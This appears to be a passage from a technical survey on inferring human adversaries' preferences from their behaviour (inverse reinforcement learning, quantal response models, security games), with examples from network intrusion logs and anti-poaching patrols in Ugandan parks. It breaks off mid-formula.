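*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar to identify the reward if shaping with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same alternative reward. Environments that barely differ also make the estimate imprecise, just as nearly equal coverages do. If the filter stopped only 5 percent of attempts, an error of 0.05 in the measured drop would be enough to make the thief look like the thrill-seeker.

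The two records need not come from the same person. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) considers two agents who act in different environments but have the same reward. Two companies could therefore combine their logs if they had good reason to believe their intruders wanted the same things.

### How much data the feasible set requires

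If the opponent always acts optimally, even more rewards fit its observed choices. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) explicitly describes the set of rewards that fit, called the feasible set. To construct a reward in this set, the defender can pick any value for each state, as before, and can also make each unused action worse by any amount.

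Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples it takes to estimate the whole feasible set. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is at most ε if every reward function in either set lies within ε of one in the other. For S states, A actions and H steps, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

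H³·S·A·(S + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

samples, and Metelli and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this rate. With 16 states, 8 actions, 18 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 14 million.

Each sample here is a test of the environment, in which the learner picks a state and an action and sees the next state. The learner needs so many samples mainly because it must estimate how likely each next state is after every action. A company that knows how its own network works can skip much of this estimation.

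Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound that also comes from not knowing the environment. They construct a large family of problems with n states and two actions, in which the opponent always picks the same action. That action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action's probabilities are almost equal. Each problem needs a different reward to explain the opponent's choice, but the observed transitions look nearly the same in all of them. Finding a reward that produces the right policy therefore takes at least on the order of n·ln(n) observations, or about 7,000 for 1,000 states, up to a constant factor.

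Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study linear Markov decision processes, in which known features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities. They prove that even when the environment is known, estimating the feasible set takes a number of observations of the opponent proportional to the number of states. This is impractical for a large network, since most intruders visit only a few machines.

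### Scoring candidate rewards instead

Lazzati and colleagues avoid this problem by testing individual reward functions. They score each candidate by its non-compatibility, the reward the opponent would have lost by behaving as observed if the candidate were its true reward function. Every reward function in the feasible set scores zero.

In their example, someone can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad soup, with rewards of 1, 0.99 and −1, and always eats the muffin. A candidate reward function that assigns 0.99, 1 and −1 is outside the feasible set because it makes the cake the best choice, but its score is only 0.01. A candidate that assigns −1, −1 and 1 scores 2.

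A candidate with a good score can still predict badly. Rewards of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also score 0.01, because the record contains no information about how the cake compares with the soup. If the muffins ran out, this candidate would predict soup.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using the record of the opponent. For each candidate, it then estimates the best achievable reward from the exploration data and the opponent's actual reward from the average features in the record. It accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. In linear problems, the number of recorded trajectories is at most of the order of

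H³·d·ln(1/δ) / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, and the number of exploration episodes is at most of the order of H⁵·d·(d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Neither depends on the number of states.

For six features, 18 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, these formulas give about 105,000 recorded attacks and 100 million exploration episodes. The earlier formula gives 14 million samples for a network with 16 states but about 5 × 10¹⁶ for one with a million states, so the advantage of the new formulas appears in large networks.

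No company has logs of 105,000 attacks by the same intruder, but testing one candidate reward takes far fewer. If the reward per step lies between −1 and 1, about 2,400 recorded attacks are enough to estimate the opponent's average reward to within 1, by Hoeffding's inequality. Lazzati and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumptions of linear Markov decision processes are too strong for many real applications. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends the guarantees to opponents who do not act optimally.

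### Several players over many steps

Defenders also act while the intruder is in the network, which makes the problem a game with many steps. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how little an observer can learn from one equilibrium in such games. In their example, two hunters each choose stag or hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. If both hunt stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The payoffs when the other hunter chooses hare could be anything, so the observer cannot tell whether hunting hare together would also be an equilibrium.

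Quantal response rules out some of these possibilities, but only the average reward of each action over what the other side does can be inferred from the record. The same limit appeared in the one-step games that Liao and colleagues studied. They also extend their method to games with many steps.

Freihaut and Ramponi can identify the rewards up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each player's action contributes separately to the reward. Few security problems meet the second condition, because it would mean that a guard on the database lowers an intruder's reward just as much when the intruder is somewhere else.

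Their bound on the number of samples grows with the product of all the players' numbers of actions. If each player has 8 actions, that product is 64 for two players and 32,768 for five. In the quantal response case with two players, the bound is also proportional to 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the smallest choice probability, so lowering ρ from 10 percent to 1 percent makes the bound 10,000 times as large.

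### Enough data, but too much computation

A record can contain enough information to determine a preference that no practical computer could extract. An argument from cryptography proves this for a preference that consists of a single bit, α. It assumes that public-key encryption is secure, so that anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. Each round works as follows:

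1. The environment publishes two encryption keys.
2. The agent picks two random strings, encrypts one with each key and posts the results. The environment can decrypt them, but the observer cannot.
3. The environment publishes a rule that assigns a bit to each string. In a random half of the rounds the two bits differ, and in the other half both are the opposite of α.
4. The agent reveals one of the strings and earns more if its bit equals α.

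When the bits differ, the agent reveals the string whose bit is α. Otherwise, it picks a string at random and reveals the opposite of α. The observer therefore sees 0 and 1 equally often, whichever value α has. Decrypting the other string in a round where the bits differ would immediately identify α. Without that decryption, an observer with realistic computing time can do no better than guess, even after very many rounds.

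The argument rules out an efficient algorithm that works in every environment. It does not show that typical problems are hard, because it uses an environment designed, with knowledge of α, to hide α. Critics make the same point about other worst-case results, such as those for scheduling and routing problems that computers often solve well enough in practice. How well the methods work on real logs matters more to a defender.

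### Six attacks on real computers

In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) estimated attackers' preferences from audit logs, which record how programs, files and network connections on a computer interact and can grow by gigabytes a day. They used public data from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which security professionals attacked computers while logging software recorded the activity. Shinde and Doshi studied four attacks on a FreeBSD machine (CADETS) and two on a Linux machine (THEIA).

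Shinde and Doshi first had to turn the logs into a list of attacker actions. They built a graph of the interactions and traced it backwards from a known sign of the attack, such as a malicious file, to the connection through which the attacker entered. They then traced it forwards to find everything that followed, and marked programs and files as untrusted if they had received data from an untrusted source. Finally, they searched the graph for patterns that match techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods.

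In their Markov decision process, the state records whether the attacker is on the machine, what privileges the attacker has, whether there is evidence of the attack, and whether the attacker has contacted an outside control server. There are eight actions, including gaining access, downloading tools, deleting evidence and leaving. Attempts to gain higher privileges can fail. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, each of which corresponds to a particular action:

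- discoverability: downloading tools, which leaves evidence
- attributability: contacting a control server, which can help to identify the attacker
- sophistication: gaining full control of the machine at the first break-in
- impact: raising privileges after the break-in
- evasion: deleting evidence
- duration: stealing data, which requires staying longer

They estimated the weights with a Bayesian method, which combines the quantal response likelihood with prior assumptions about the reward. They also grouped features with similar weights, and the table lists the group with the highest weights in each attack.

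| Attack | Actions | Features with the highest weights |
|---|---|---|
| CADETS-1 | 18 | attributability, evasion, discoverability, impact, sophistication |
| CADETS-2 | 7 | attributability, discoverability |
| CADETS-3 | 55 | attributability, impact, evasion, discoverability |
| CADETS-4 | 17 | attributability, discoverability, impact |
| THEIA-1 | 12 | attributability, discoverability, impact |
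| THEIA-2 | 11 | evasion, discoverability, attributability, impact |

There is no direct record of what the attackers wanted, so Shinde and Doshi compared these groups with the features that stood out in the reports on each attack. They matched exactly in five of the six attacks, and in CADETS-1 the estimate also included evasion. Shinde and Doshi also estimated the weights with a maximum likelihood method that does not need a model of the transitions. The rank correlation between these weights and the Bayesian ones was 0.94 in four attacks, 0.82 in CADETS-2 and 0.77 in CADETS-4. The correlation in CADETS-4 was not significant at the 5 percent level. The Bayesian method reproduced the value of the observed behaviour more closely in five of the six attacks.

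This evidence is weaker than it seems because each feature corresponds to one action, so listing the actions that occurred in each attack gives the same groups as the table. For example, the logs contain no data theft, and duration has a low weight everywhere. Attackers may download tools because they need them for a later step, but in this model a download changes only whether there is evidence on the machine, so a high weight on discoverability doesn't mean that attackers like to leave evidence.

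The method can also produce a negative weight for a goal that the attacker wanted but couldn't achieve. The CADETS-2 attacker never gained higher privileges or deleted the downloaded file, and the estimated weights on impact and evasion are negative. An attacker who wanted impact and evasion but lacked the skill would have left a similar record.

Shinde and Doshi suggest that such preferences could serve as a signature for recognising attackers who change their tools. The six attacks produce only four different groups of top features, so the groups alone would not distinguish all the attackers. Testing the idea would require several attacks by the same attacker with different tools. Shinde and Doshi leave predicting an attacker's behaviour on other machines to future work.

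Rucker and colleagues simulated the opponent, so they could check their results against its known strategy. In each of 36 battles in a combat game, the opponent followed one of three strategies: attacking head-on, flanking or falling back. The researchers estimated a reward function for each battle from the fighters' positions and health, recorded every three seconds, and could identify the strategies from these rewards.

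### Opponents who are still learning

The methods above assume that the opponent has settled on a policy. New attackers are often still changing their policies, and those changes can reveal their preferences. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume that a learner keeps adjusting its policy in the direction that increases its expected reward fastest.

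Suppose an intruder attacks the file server with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and the mail server otherwise, and adjusts t after each batch of attacks. If the file server is worth g more than the mail server, expected reward rises with t at a rate of p·(1 − p)·g, which is g/4 at t = 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the intruder changes t by 0.2·g/4, so a change from 0 to 0.1 implies that g is 2.

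With several features, each change in the policy is a linear function of the reward weights, so least squares gives the weights. Ramponi and colleagues also cover the realistic case where the observer sees only the actions. Their algorithm, LOGEL, first estimates the policy at each stage by maximum likelihood, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. If the learning rate is unknown, the observer can determine only its product with the weights, just as ordinary choices determine only β·θ.

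The changes can be hard to detect. In the example, the share of attacks on the file server rises only from 50 to 52.5 percent. Measuring each share with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 10,000 attacks before the change and 10,000 after.

*One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, by Guha, James and colleagues, infers rewards from only one run of a learner that tries options with unknown rewards. At the end of each phase, the learner drops the options that seem worse than the best by more than a set margin, then halves the margin for the next phase. The phase in which it drops an option therefore shows roughly how much worse that option is. If it drops an option when the margin is 0.25, that option's true reward is probably between 0.25 and 0.5 below the best option's.

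The observer can use least squares to estimate the weights of a linear reward from these gaps, but must know which algorithm the learner uses, which option is best and what that option is worth. The error after T rounds is at most on the order of T^(−(ω − 1)/(2ω)), where ω ≥ 1 depends on how smoothly the available options surround the best one. For ω = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. For large ω, it takes only about four times as many, which is close to the best possible.

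## Does a more accurate estimate of the opponent lead to a better defence?

An estimate of the opponent leads to a good defence if it is accurate at every level of coverage, but may lead to a poor one if it is accurate only on average or only where the defender has already patrolled. How much a given error weakens the defence also depends on how sharply the opponent responds to small differences in utility.

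### From errors in utility to losses in payoff

Haghtalab and colleagues prove their 8ε bound by tracing how errors in the estimated utilities affect the defender's payoff. The estimates are within ε of the true utilities at every coverage. As before, ε is at most 1/4 and the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

1. In the quantal response formula, the numerator and the denominator are each off by a factor between exp(−ε) and exp(ε). Each predicted attack probability therefore lies between exp(−2ε) and exp(2ε) times the true one, so it is off by at most a fraction 4ε of its true value.
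2. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the errors in them add up to at most 4ε. No payoff is larger than 1 in size, so the predicted payoff of any defence is also off by at most 4ε.
3. The defence that looks best may look 4ε better than it is, and the truly best one may look 4ε worse than it is. The first can therefore be at most 8ε worse than the second.

The factor of 8 is larger than necessary. If the defender overestimates some attack probabilities, it must underestimate others by the same total. With this constraint, the errors sum to at most ε, and the loss is at most 2ε.

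The actual loss is often far smaller still. If the rangers count every successful attack as equally bad, their best coverage against the quantal response poacher with β = 1 is about (0.40, 0.49, 0.11), at which 62.8 percent of attacks succeed. If they overestimate the utility of A by 0.1 and underestimate that of B by 0.1, they would choose about (0.42, 0.47, 0.11), which raises the share of successful attacks by only 0.04 percentage points. The payoff hardly changes near the best coverage, so halving a small error typically cuts the loss to a quarter.

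Against a best-responding poacher, the same errors do much more harm. The best coverage is (0.4, 0.6, 0), which makes him indifferent between A and B, and 40 percent of attacks succeed if he picks B. With the errors above, the rangers would choose (0.44, 0.56, 0), and 44 percent would succeed. If both errors had the opposite sign, the rangers would choose (0.36, 0.64, 0) and expect an attack on B. The poacher would attack A instead and succeed 64 percent of the time.

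### Keeping a margin against a best-responding opponent

The rangers can protect themselves by making B clearly better than A for the poacher. Wu and colleagues measure how far a defender can do this. For each of the opponent's options, they find the defender strategy that makes that option better for the opponent than every alternative by the largest possible margin. The smallest of these margins is the inducibility gap, σ.

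With one team in the park, the largest margin is 1.25 for A, 2.33 for B and −0.2 for C. The margin for C is negative because the rangers cannot make C the poacher's best option. The park's inducibility gap is therefore −0.2.

Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for games in which the estimated gap is more than 5ε. The defender first computes the best strategy under the estimated payoffs and the option that the opponent should pick in response. It then mixes this strategy with the one that gives that option its largest margin, using a weight of about 3ε/σ for the second strategy. The mixture makes the option better than the others by at least 3ε. If no estimated payoff is off by more than ε, apart from constants that don't affect behaviour, errors can reduce this margin by at most 2ε, so the opponent still picks the intended option. For defender payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

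6ε / (σ − 2ε).

The theorem requires the errors in all the payoffs to add up to at most ε, but the proof needs only the largest error to be that small. The proof also uses only the margins of the options that the best defences induce, so the rangers can still use the method for B even though C has a negative margin. Where they wrongly chose (0.36, 0.64, 0), mixing in about 12 percent of a strategy that never covers B changes the coverage to (0.393, 0.562, 0.045). The poacher then attacks B and succeeds 44 percent of the time, instead of attacking A and succeeding 64 percent of the time.

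This guarantee holds only if the opponent best-responds when the defender uses the strategy, even though Wu and colleagues' estimation method relies on an opponent that makes errors. Their example of an opponent with a good and a bad option, worth 1 and 0.9 to it, shows why the difference matters. The inducibility gap there is −0.1. If p is the probability of the bad option, then p = 1/(1 + exp(0.1·β)), and the defender's expected payoffs are

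first action: 100·p + 0.9·(1 − p)

second action: −99·p + 1.1·(1 − p).

| β | Bad option chosen | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 40.7 | −39.1 |
| 8 | 31% | 31.6 | −29.9 |
| 16 | 17% | 17.5 | −15.7 |
| 69 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best response | 0% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The second action is better only if β exceeds about 69, far above the 4 to 16 found in experiments with people. A defender who knew the opponent's payoffs exactly but assumed the opponent always best-responds would pick the second action and lose about 30 at β = 8. A defender who allowed for errors could overestimate the gap between the two options fourfold, at 0.4 instead of 0.1, and still pick the first action. If the defender doesn't know β, the first action is safer, because it does at most 0.2 worse than the second.

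### Why good predictions can go with a poor defence

Sinha and colleagues assume only that the learner's predictions are accurate on average over coverages like those in the record. Let α again be the learner's excess loss in log-likelihood relative to the best function in its class, and suppose for simplicity that this class contains the true response. They show that the errors in the predicted attack probabilities add up to at most √2·Δ, where Δ = α^(1/3), for all but a fraction Δ of coverages, weighted by how often they occur in the data.

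To turn this into a guarantee for the defence, they assume that attack probabilities change smoothly with coverage. They also assume that more than a fraction Δ of the data comes from coverages within a small distance r of the truly best defence, and that the same is true of the defence that looks best. The learner can be badly wrong on at most a fraction Δ of the data, so there must be some coverage near each of these two defences where it predicts well. Smoothness carries this accuracy over to the defences themselves. The loss is then at most

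2√2·Δ + (K + 1 + 6K̂)·r,

where K and K̂ limit how fast the true response and the learned utilities can change. (The theorem as printed refers to the payoff the defender predicts, but the proof bounds the one it actually gets.)

The first term shrinks slowly. Since α falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, halving Δ takes about 64 times as many attacks. The second term doesn't shrink if the rangers keep recording attacks under the same coverages.

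The assumption about the data is also hard to check, because the defender doesn't know which defence is best. Sinha and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the record contains only one coverage, and its payoff is far below the best. A learner can then satisfy the accuracy guarantee and still be as wrong about other coverages as the rangers who believed the poacher ignored patrols.

The bound was meant to explain why models that predicted an adversary's behaviour well had led to defences that performed poorly. Sinha and colleagues attribute this earlier observation to *Beware the Soothsayer* (2015), a paper on intercepting smuggled goods such as drugs and ivory.

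### Training the model on the defender's payoff

One estimate can lead to a much better defence than another with the same average error. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, by Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, considers a best-responding attacker who values two targets at 0.7 and 0.3. The defender wants to minimise the chance of a successful attack on either target. With one resource, the defender's best plan is to cover each target in proportion to its estimated value.

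If the defender estimates the attacker's values for the two targets at 0.6 and 0.4, when they are really 0.7 and 0.3, the attacker picks the first target and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the defender estimates them at 0.8 and 0.2, the attacker picks the second and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Both estimates are off by 0.1 for each target, but the first leads to fewer successful attacks. If the defender's losses equal the attacker's gains, however, the second estimate is better, with an expected loss of 0.24 compared with 0.28 for the first. Which error is worse therefore can't be determined from a measure of accuracy that ignores the defender's payoffs.

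Perrault and colleagues therefore train a neural network to produce a good defence instead of accurate predictions. The network estimates how attractive each target is from its features, and the training repeats the following steps:

1. Predict the attacks and compute the best coverage against these predictions.
2. Estimate how the attackers in the training data would have responded to that coverage.
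3. Calculate the defender's payoff and change the network's weights in the direction that increases it.

For the second step, the defender works out the targets' relative attractiveness from the attack frequencies under the old coverage, then puts the new coverage into the quantal response formula. This requires the weight on coverage, which the defender must estimate separately by varying the coverage of the same targets. For the third step, the method approximates the defender's optimisation problem with a quadratic one near its solution, which shows how the best coverage changes with the predictions.

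The usual approach fits the network to past attacks and then optimises the defence. In simulations with 8 or 24 targets, training the network on the payoff instead gave better defences when data were scarce or there were many features. With 8 targets and 50 training games, the difference was clear with up to 10 attacks per game but not significant with 12 or more.

They also used experiments in which people played the attacker, with 44 games for each number of targets and 30 to 45 attacks per game. The reported gains were largest with 24 targets, reaching 66 percent with one attack per training game, although the p-value for that result was 0.062. With 5 to 30 attacks per game, the gains for 24 targets were smaller but clearly significant. For 8 targets, the gains reached 28 percent when the number of attacks varied and 33 percent when the number of games varied, but most of the differences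 were not significant. With only 5 training games of 8 targets, the usual approach was significantly better.

The percentages appear to compare improvements over a defender who assumes that all targets are equally attractive, so they can be large even if the payoffs differ little. Nobody faced the new coverages, so the payoffs come from a model of the attackers fitted to the recorded choices. The experiment doesn't show how people would have responded to the new coverages.

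The method predicted less accurately overall than the usual approach, with a cross-entropy (average log loss) 2 to 20 percent higher. In simulations, its errors were smaller for targets that mattered more to the defender's payoff and larger for the rest. Perrault and colleagues also tested whether the method's advantage came from handling uncertainty about the attacker better. The results contradicted that explanation, because the advantage was greater when the usual approach predicted well.

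### What the poaching data show

Sinha and colleagues tested their models on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which contained 655 attacks in 2012 across 2,423 one-square-kilometre cells. They split the data at random into training and test sets 100 times and measured the error in the log-likelihood. In 99 of the 100 splits, the error was no more than 2.9 for the model with shared weights, 2.47 when every cell had its own constant, and 2.15 for the flexible Lipschitz model.

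These results concern prediction under a single year's patrols and do not show which model would have produced the best patrols for the next year. Sinha and colleagues also used data from an online experiment with 16 coverages and about 40 attacks under each. They trained the models on 11 coverages and tested them on the other 5, and the flexible model did worse than the simple one. They attribute this to the small number of attacks and the participants' simpler behaviour, but predicting responses to new coverages is also closer to what a defender has to do.

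Field tests have mostly checked whether rangers find snares where a model predicts them. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, consider the first such test in Queen Elizabeth National Park inconclusive because it had no control group. A later test compared areas of high and low predicted risk and gave more convincing evidence, but only 9 percent of the area tested was high-risk.

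Xu and colleagues ran larger tests in Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, with three levels of predicted risk. Rangers found signs of poaching in 38 cells in Murchison Falls and removed more than 1,000 snares in one month in Srepok. On historical data, patrol plans that accounted for uncertainty in the predictions increased the estimated number of detected snares by an average of 30 percent.

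Finding more snares is useful because each one removed may save an animal, but the number found is an ambiguous measure of a defence. It can fall because patrols are deterring poachers, and it may be high when a plan sends rangers to the same busy area every week without reducing poaching. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) studies deterrence directly, using records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls between 2010 and 2016. According to Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, earlier work has found that more patrols reduce poaching in a cell but move some of it to neighbouring cells.

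Kong and colleagues developed a model that allows for such spillovers and for snares that rangers miss. They measured how well it ranked cells by risk, on a scale where 1 means that every cell with detected poaching ranks above all the others. For Queen Elizabeth, the model scored an average of 0.205 over three test years, compared with 0.186 for logistic regression. Five other machine learning methods, including a transformer and a diffusion model, scored between 0.155 and 0.167, so more flexible models did not necessarily predict better.

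The researchers did not test whether more accurate predictions led to better patrols, and their field pilots in Murchison Falls and Cross River were still at the planning stage. To find out how much a better model helps, a ranger service would have to randomly assign patrol plans from two models to comparable areas, then count the remaining snares with equal search effort in each.

### A few defences repeated often, or many different ones?

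Haghtalab and colleagues recommend observing many attacks under each of a few coverages, whereas Sinha and colleagues recommend observing attacks under a wider variety of coverages. The two recommendations rest on different assumptions about the opponent.

If the utility is linear in known features and the opponent follows quantal response, a few coverages are enough, because the responses to them determine the responses to all others. The accuracy of the maximum likelihood estimate depends on the average Fisher information, a symmetric d × d matrix with d·(d + 1)/2 separate entries. Carathéodory's theorem implies that any average of such matrices is also a weighted average of at most d·(d + 1)/2 + 1 of them. For the park's five weights, 16 well-chosen coverages can therefore provide as much information as any plan with thousands of coverages.

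Repeating a coverage does not in itself help maximum likelihood estimation, though it matters for Haghtalab and colleagues' explicit formula, which fails if a target has no attacks. Wu and colleagues' method PURE does better than random strategies, but this is not clear evidence that repetition helps, because PURE's strategies also differ from each other much more than random ones do.

If the response can have any smooth shape, observations at one coverage provide little information about the response at distant coverages. For example, if a target's utility can change by up to 3 per unit of coverage and is known exactly at a coverage of 0.2, it could still be up to 0.9 higher or lower at 0.5. The defender then needs observations close to any defence it might want to use.

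| Goal | Assumed response | Where to collect observations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict attacks under present patrols | any | present coverages |
| Find a good defence | linear utility, quantal response | a few coverages that differ as much as possible |
| Find a good defence | any smooth response | many coverages, mainly where good defences may lie |
| Check whether utility is linear | linear utility, quantal response | more coverages than the weights require |

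Three coverages in the park give six equations for five weights, which leaves only one equation to check the model. A fourth coverage adds two more. Rangers who make all their observations under three coverages may get a precise estimate without finding out that the poacher's response is curved.

A defender can also collect data in stages. It can start with a few very different coverages, compute the defence that looks best, use it and add the responses to the record. This provides observations near that defence, which is one of the conditions in Sinha and colleagues' bound. It does not ensure observations near the truly best defence, because the defences computed from a wrong model may never come close to it. The defender can reduce this risk by occasionally using coverages that score slightly lower under the model but differ from those already tried.

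## What if the opponent does not follow the assumed choice model?

A defender with the wrong choice model can mistake an opponent's errors for preferences. Suppose a second poacher fears patrols half as much as the first, with w = (−1, −1.5, −0.5) instead of (−2, −3, −1), but believes every coverage is twice as high as it is. At the coverage (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), his utilities are again 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3. As long as no coverage exceeds 0.5, the two poachers choose with the same probabilities, so the rangers cannot tell them apart from any record of snares. If the rangers then put up signs showing the true coverages, only the second poacher will change his behaviour, raising his share of attacks at B from 39 to 53 percent.

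### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. Their argument has four steps:

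1. Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour.
2. More data does not help. The argument already grants the observer full knowledge of what the agent would do in every state.
3. A preference for simple explanations does not help either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.
4. The explanations that people would find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones.

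The first two steps set this ambiguity apart from potential-based shaping, which a defender can resolve by watching the opponent in sufficiently different environments.

For the third step, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They construct three absurd explanations, which for a poacher would be as follows:

- He wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
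- He gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- He gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what he does, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation, including the simplest, generates the behaviour when its planner is applied to its reward function. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations. So none of the three can be much longer than the simplest explanation, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly.

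A similar argument shows that we cannot tell whether the opponent wants something or its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation. Quantal response with utilities of −0.6, −0.5 and 0.3 and a β of −1 gives the same attack probabilities as utilities of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3 and a β of 1. The first version describes a poacher who systematically favours what he likes least, but it is almost as simple as the second because it adds only a few minus signs.

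The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation must specify how strong every bias is, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that a very long search has found no simple rule for separating preferences from errors. These points make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it. The argument about opposite preferences does not depend on it, because even if the true explanation were the simplest one, its mirror image would be almost as simple.

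A defender often doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity. The poacher and his mirror image respond identically to every patrol plan, so the rangers can choose a plan without knowing which one they face. That knowledge becomes necessary if the opponent's errors might change, for instance because he gains experience or the rangers publish their coverage.

### Evidence from outside the record

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

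A defender can support some of these assumptions with experiments. When researchers set the payoffs and pay participants according to their score, they largely know the reward function, so they can infer the planner from the choices. The defender can then assume that real opponents make similar errors. This may be wrong, since a poacher has more at stake than someone playing for a small bonus, but researchers can check how well a model fitted to one group predicts the choices of another.

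Other kinds of evidence can help. The rangers could ask arrested poachers how often they think each valley is patrolled, which would distinguish the two poachers in the opening example. They could find out from local markets whether poachers sell meat or ivory. Using this evidence also requires assumptions, such as that the poachers answer honestly, but these differ from the choice model's assumptions. If this evidence and the choice model lead to the same conclusion, the rangers have more reason to believe it.

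An apparent error may also come from missing data. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a doctor's near-optimal decision can look like a mistake if the data omit something the doctor saw. Their method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. Similarly, a poacher who enters a heavily patrolled valley may have heard that the rangers' car had broken down. If a small change to the recorded observations would explain many odd choices, the defender should look for missing information before lowering its estimate of β.

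### Models tested on people

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, asked whether a defender should model human errors at all. The robust method MATCH avoids such a model by choosing a coverage that limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from its best option, relative to how much the attacker loses. In an earlier comparison on more than 100 games, MATCH outperformed a defender who assumed plain quantal response, even after researchers re-estimated the rationality parameter from ample data.

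Nguyen and colleagues kept quantal response but replaced the attacker's expected utility with a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty, a model called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR). They estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games with eight targets and three guards, and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Adding ten percentage points of coverage therefore deters an attacker about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 units, on a scale where payoffs run from −10 to 10.

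SUQR's sum is odd as a theory of rational choice, because a higher reward makes a target more attractive even if a guard is certain to be there. It still described people's choices much better than plain quantal response did. In a test on 100 other games, the observed choices were statistically compatible with SUQR in 51 percent and with plain quantal response in 8 percent. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the sum lowered SUQR's figure to 44 percent.

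The researchers then compared defences in 22 games. At least 45 online workers played each eight-target game, and 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit played the same games. Across all the experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table counts the games in which the difference in the defender's payoff was statistically significant.

| Attackers | Targets | SUQR defence compared with | SUQR better | SUQR worse |
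|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | MATCH | 13 | 1 |
| Online workers | 8 | MATCH with SUQR's utility | 8 | 2 |
| Online workers | 8 | MATCH with a tuned loss limit | 8 | 2 |
| Online workers | 8 | MATCH with both changes | 5 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 | MATCH | 6 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 | defence against best response | 19 | 0 |
| Online workers | 24 | MATCH, old SUQR weights | 8 | 3 |
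| Online workers | 24 | MATCH, re-estimated SUQR weights | 11 | 1 |

Modelling the attacker improved even the robust method, MATCH. The version that uses SUQR for both its utility and its loss limit beat the original in eight games and lost in one. The small difference between this version and the SUQR defence suggests that an accurate utility matters more than how the defender uses it.

The experts were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with an estimated rationality parameter of 0.91 instead of 0.77 under plain quantal response. They were still far from best response, and weights learned from the online workers produced a useful defence against the experts. This is some evidence that a model of errors can carry over between groups. The weights did not carry over fully to larger games, where re-estimating them from 388 choices in games of that size improved the results.

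Two features of the design probably make the differences larger than they would be in practice. The researchers selected games in which the methods produced clearly different coverages. In the experiments with online workers, they also removed participants who did not choose the obviously best target in a trial game, but a ranger service cannot exclude careless poachers.

### When past results change later choices

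SUQR treats each choice as if the attacker had no memory. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, tested it over five rounds of a poaching game. Participants saw a park with 25 cells and nine rangers, along with each cell's coverage and animal density, then chose where to put a snare. Between 42 and 49 people started each version of the game, and an average of 38 completed all five rounds. The 20 versions took 46 weeks in total.

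In the first round, people mostly chose cells with low to moderate coverage and avoided cells with very high coverage. But with data from 48 people, SUQR gave coverage a positive weight (2.876 in one layout and 1.435 in another), as if patrols attracted poachers. Kar and colleagues prove that a positive weight makes a fixed, unrandomised deployment look best, which leaves some cells permanently unguarded.

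The researchers attribute the wrong sign to the assumption that people respond to coverage in a straight line. They replaced coverage x with the perceived coverage

f(x) = δ·x^γ / (δ·x^γ + (1 − x)^γ),

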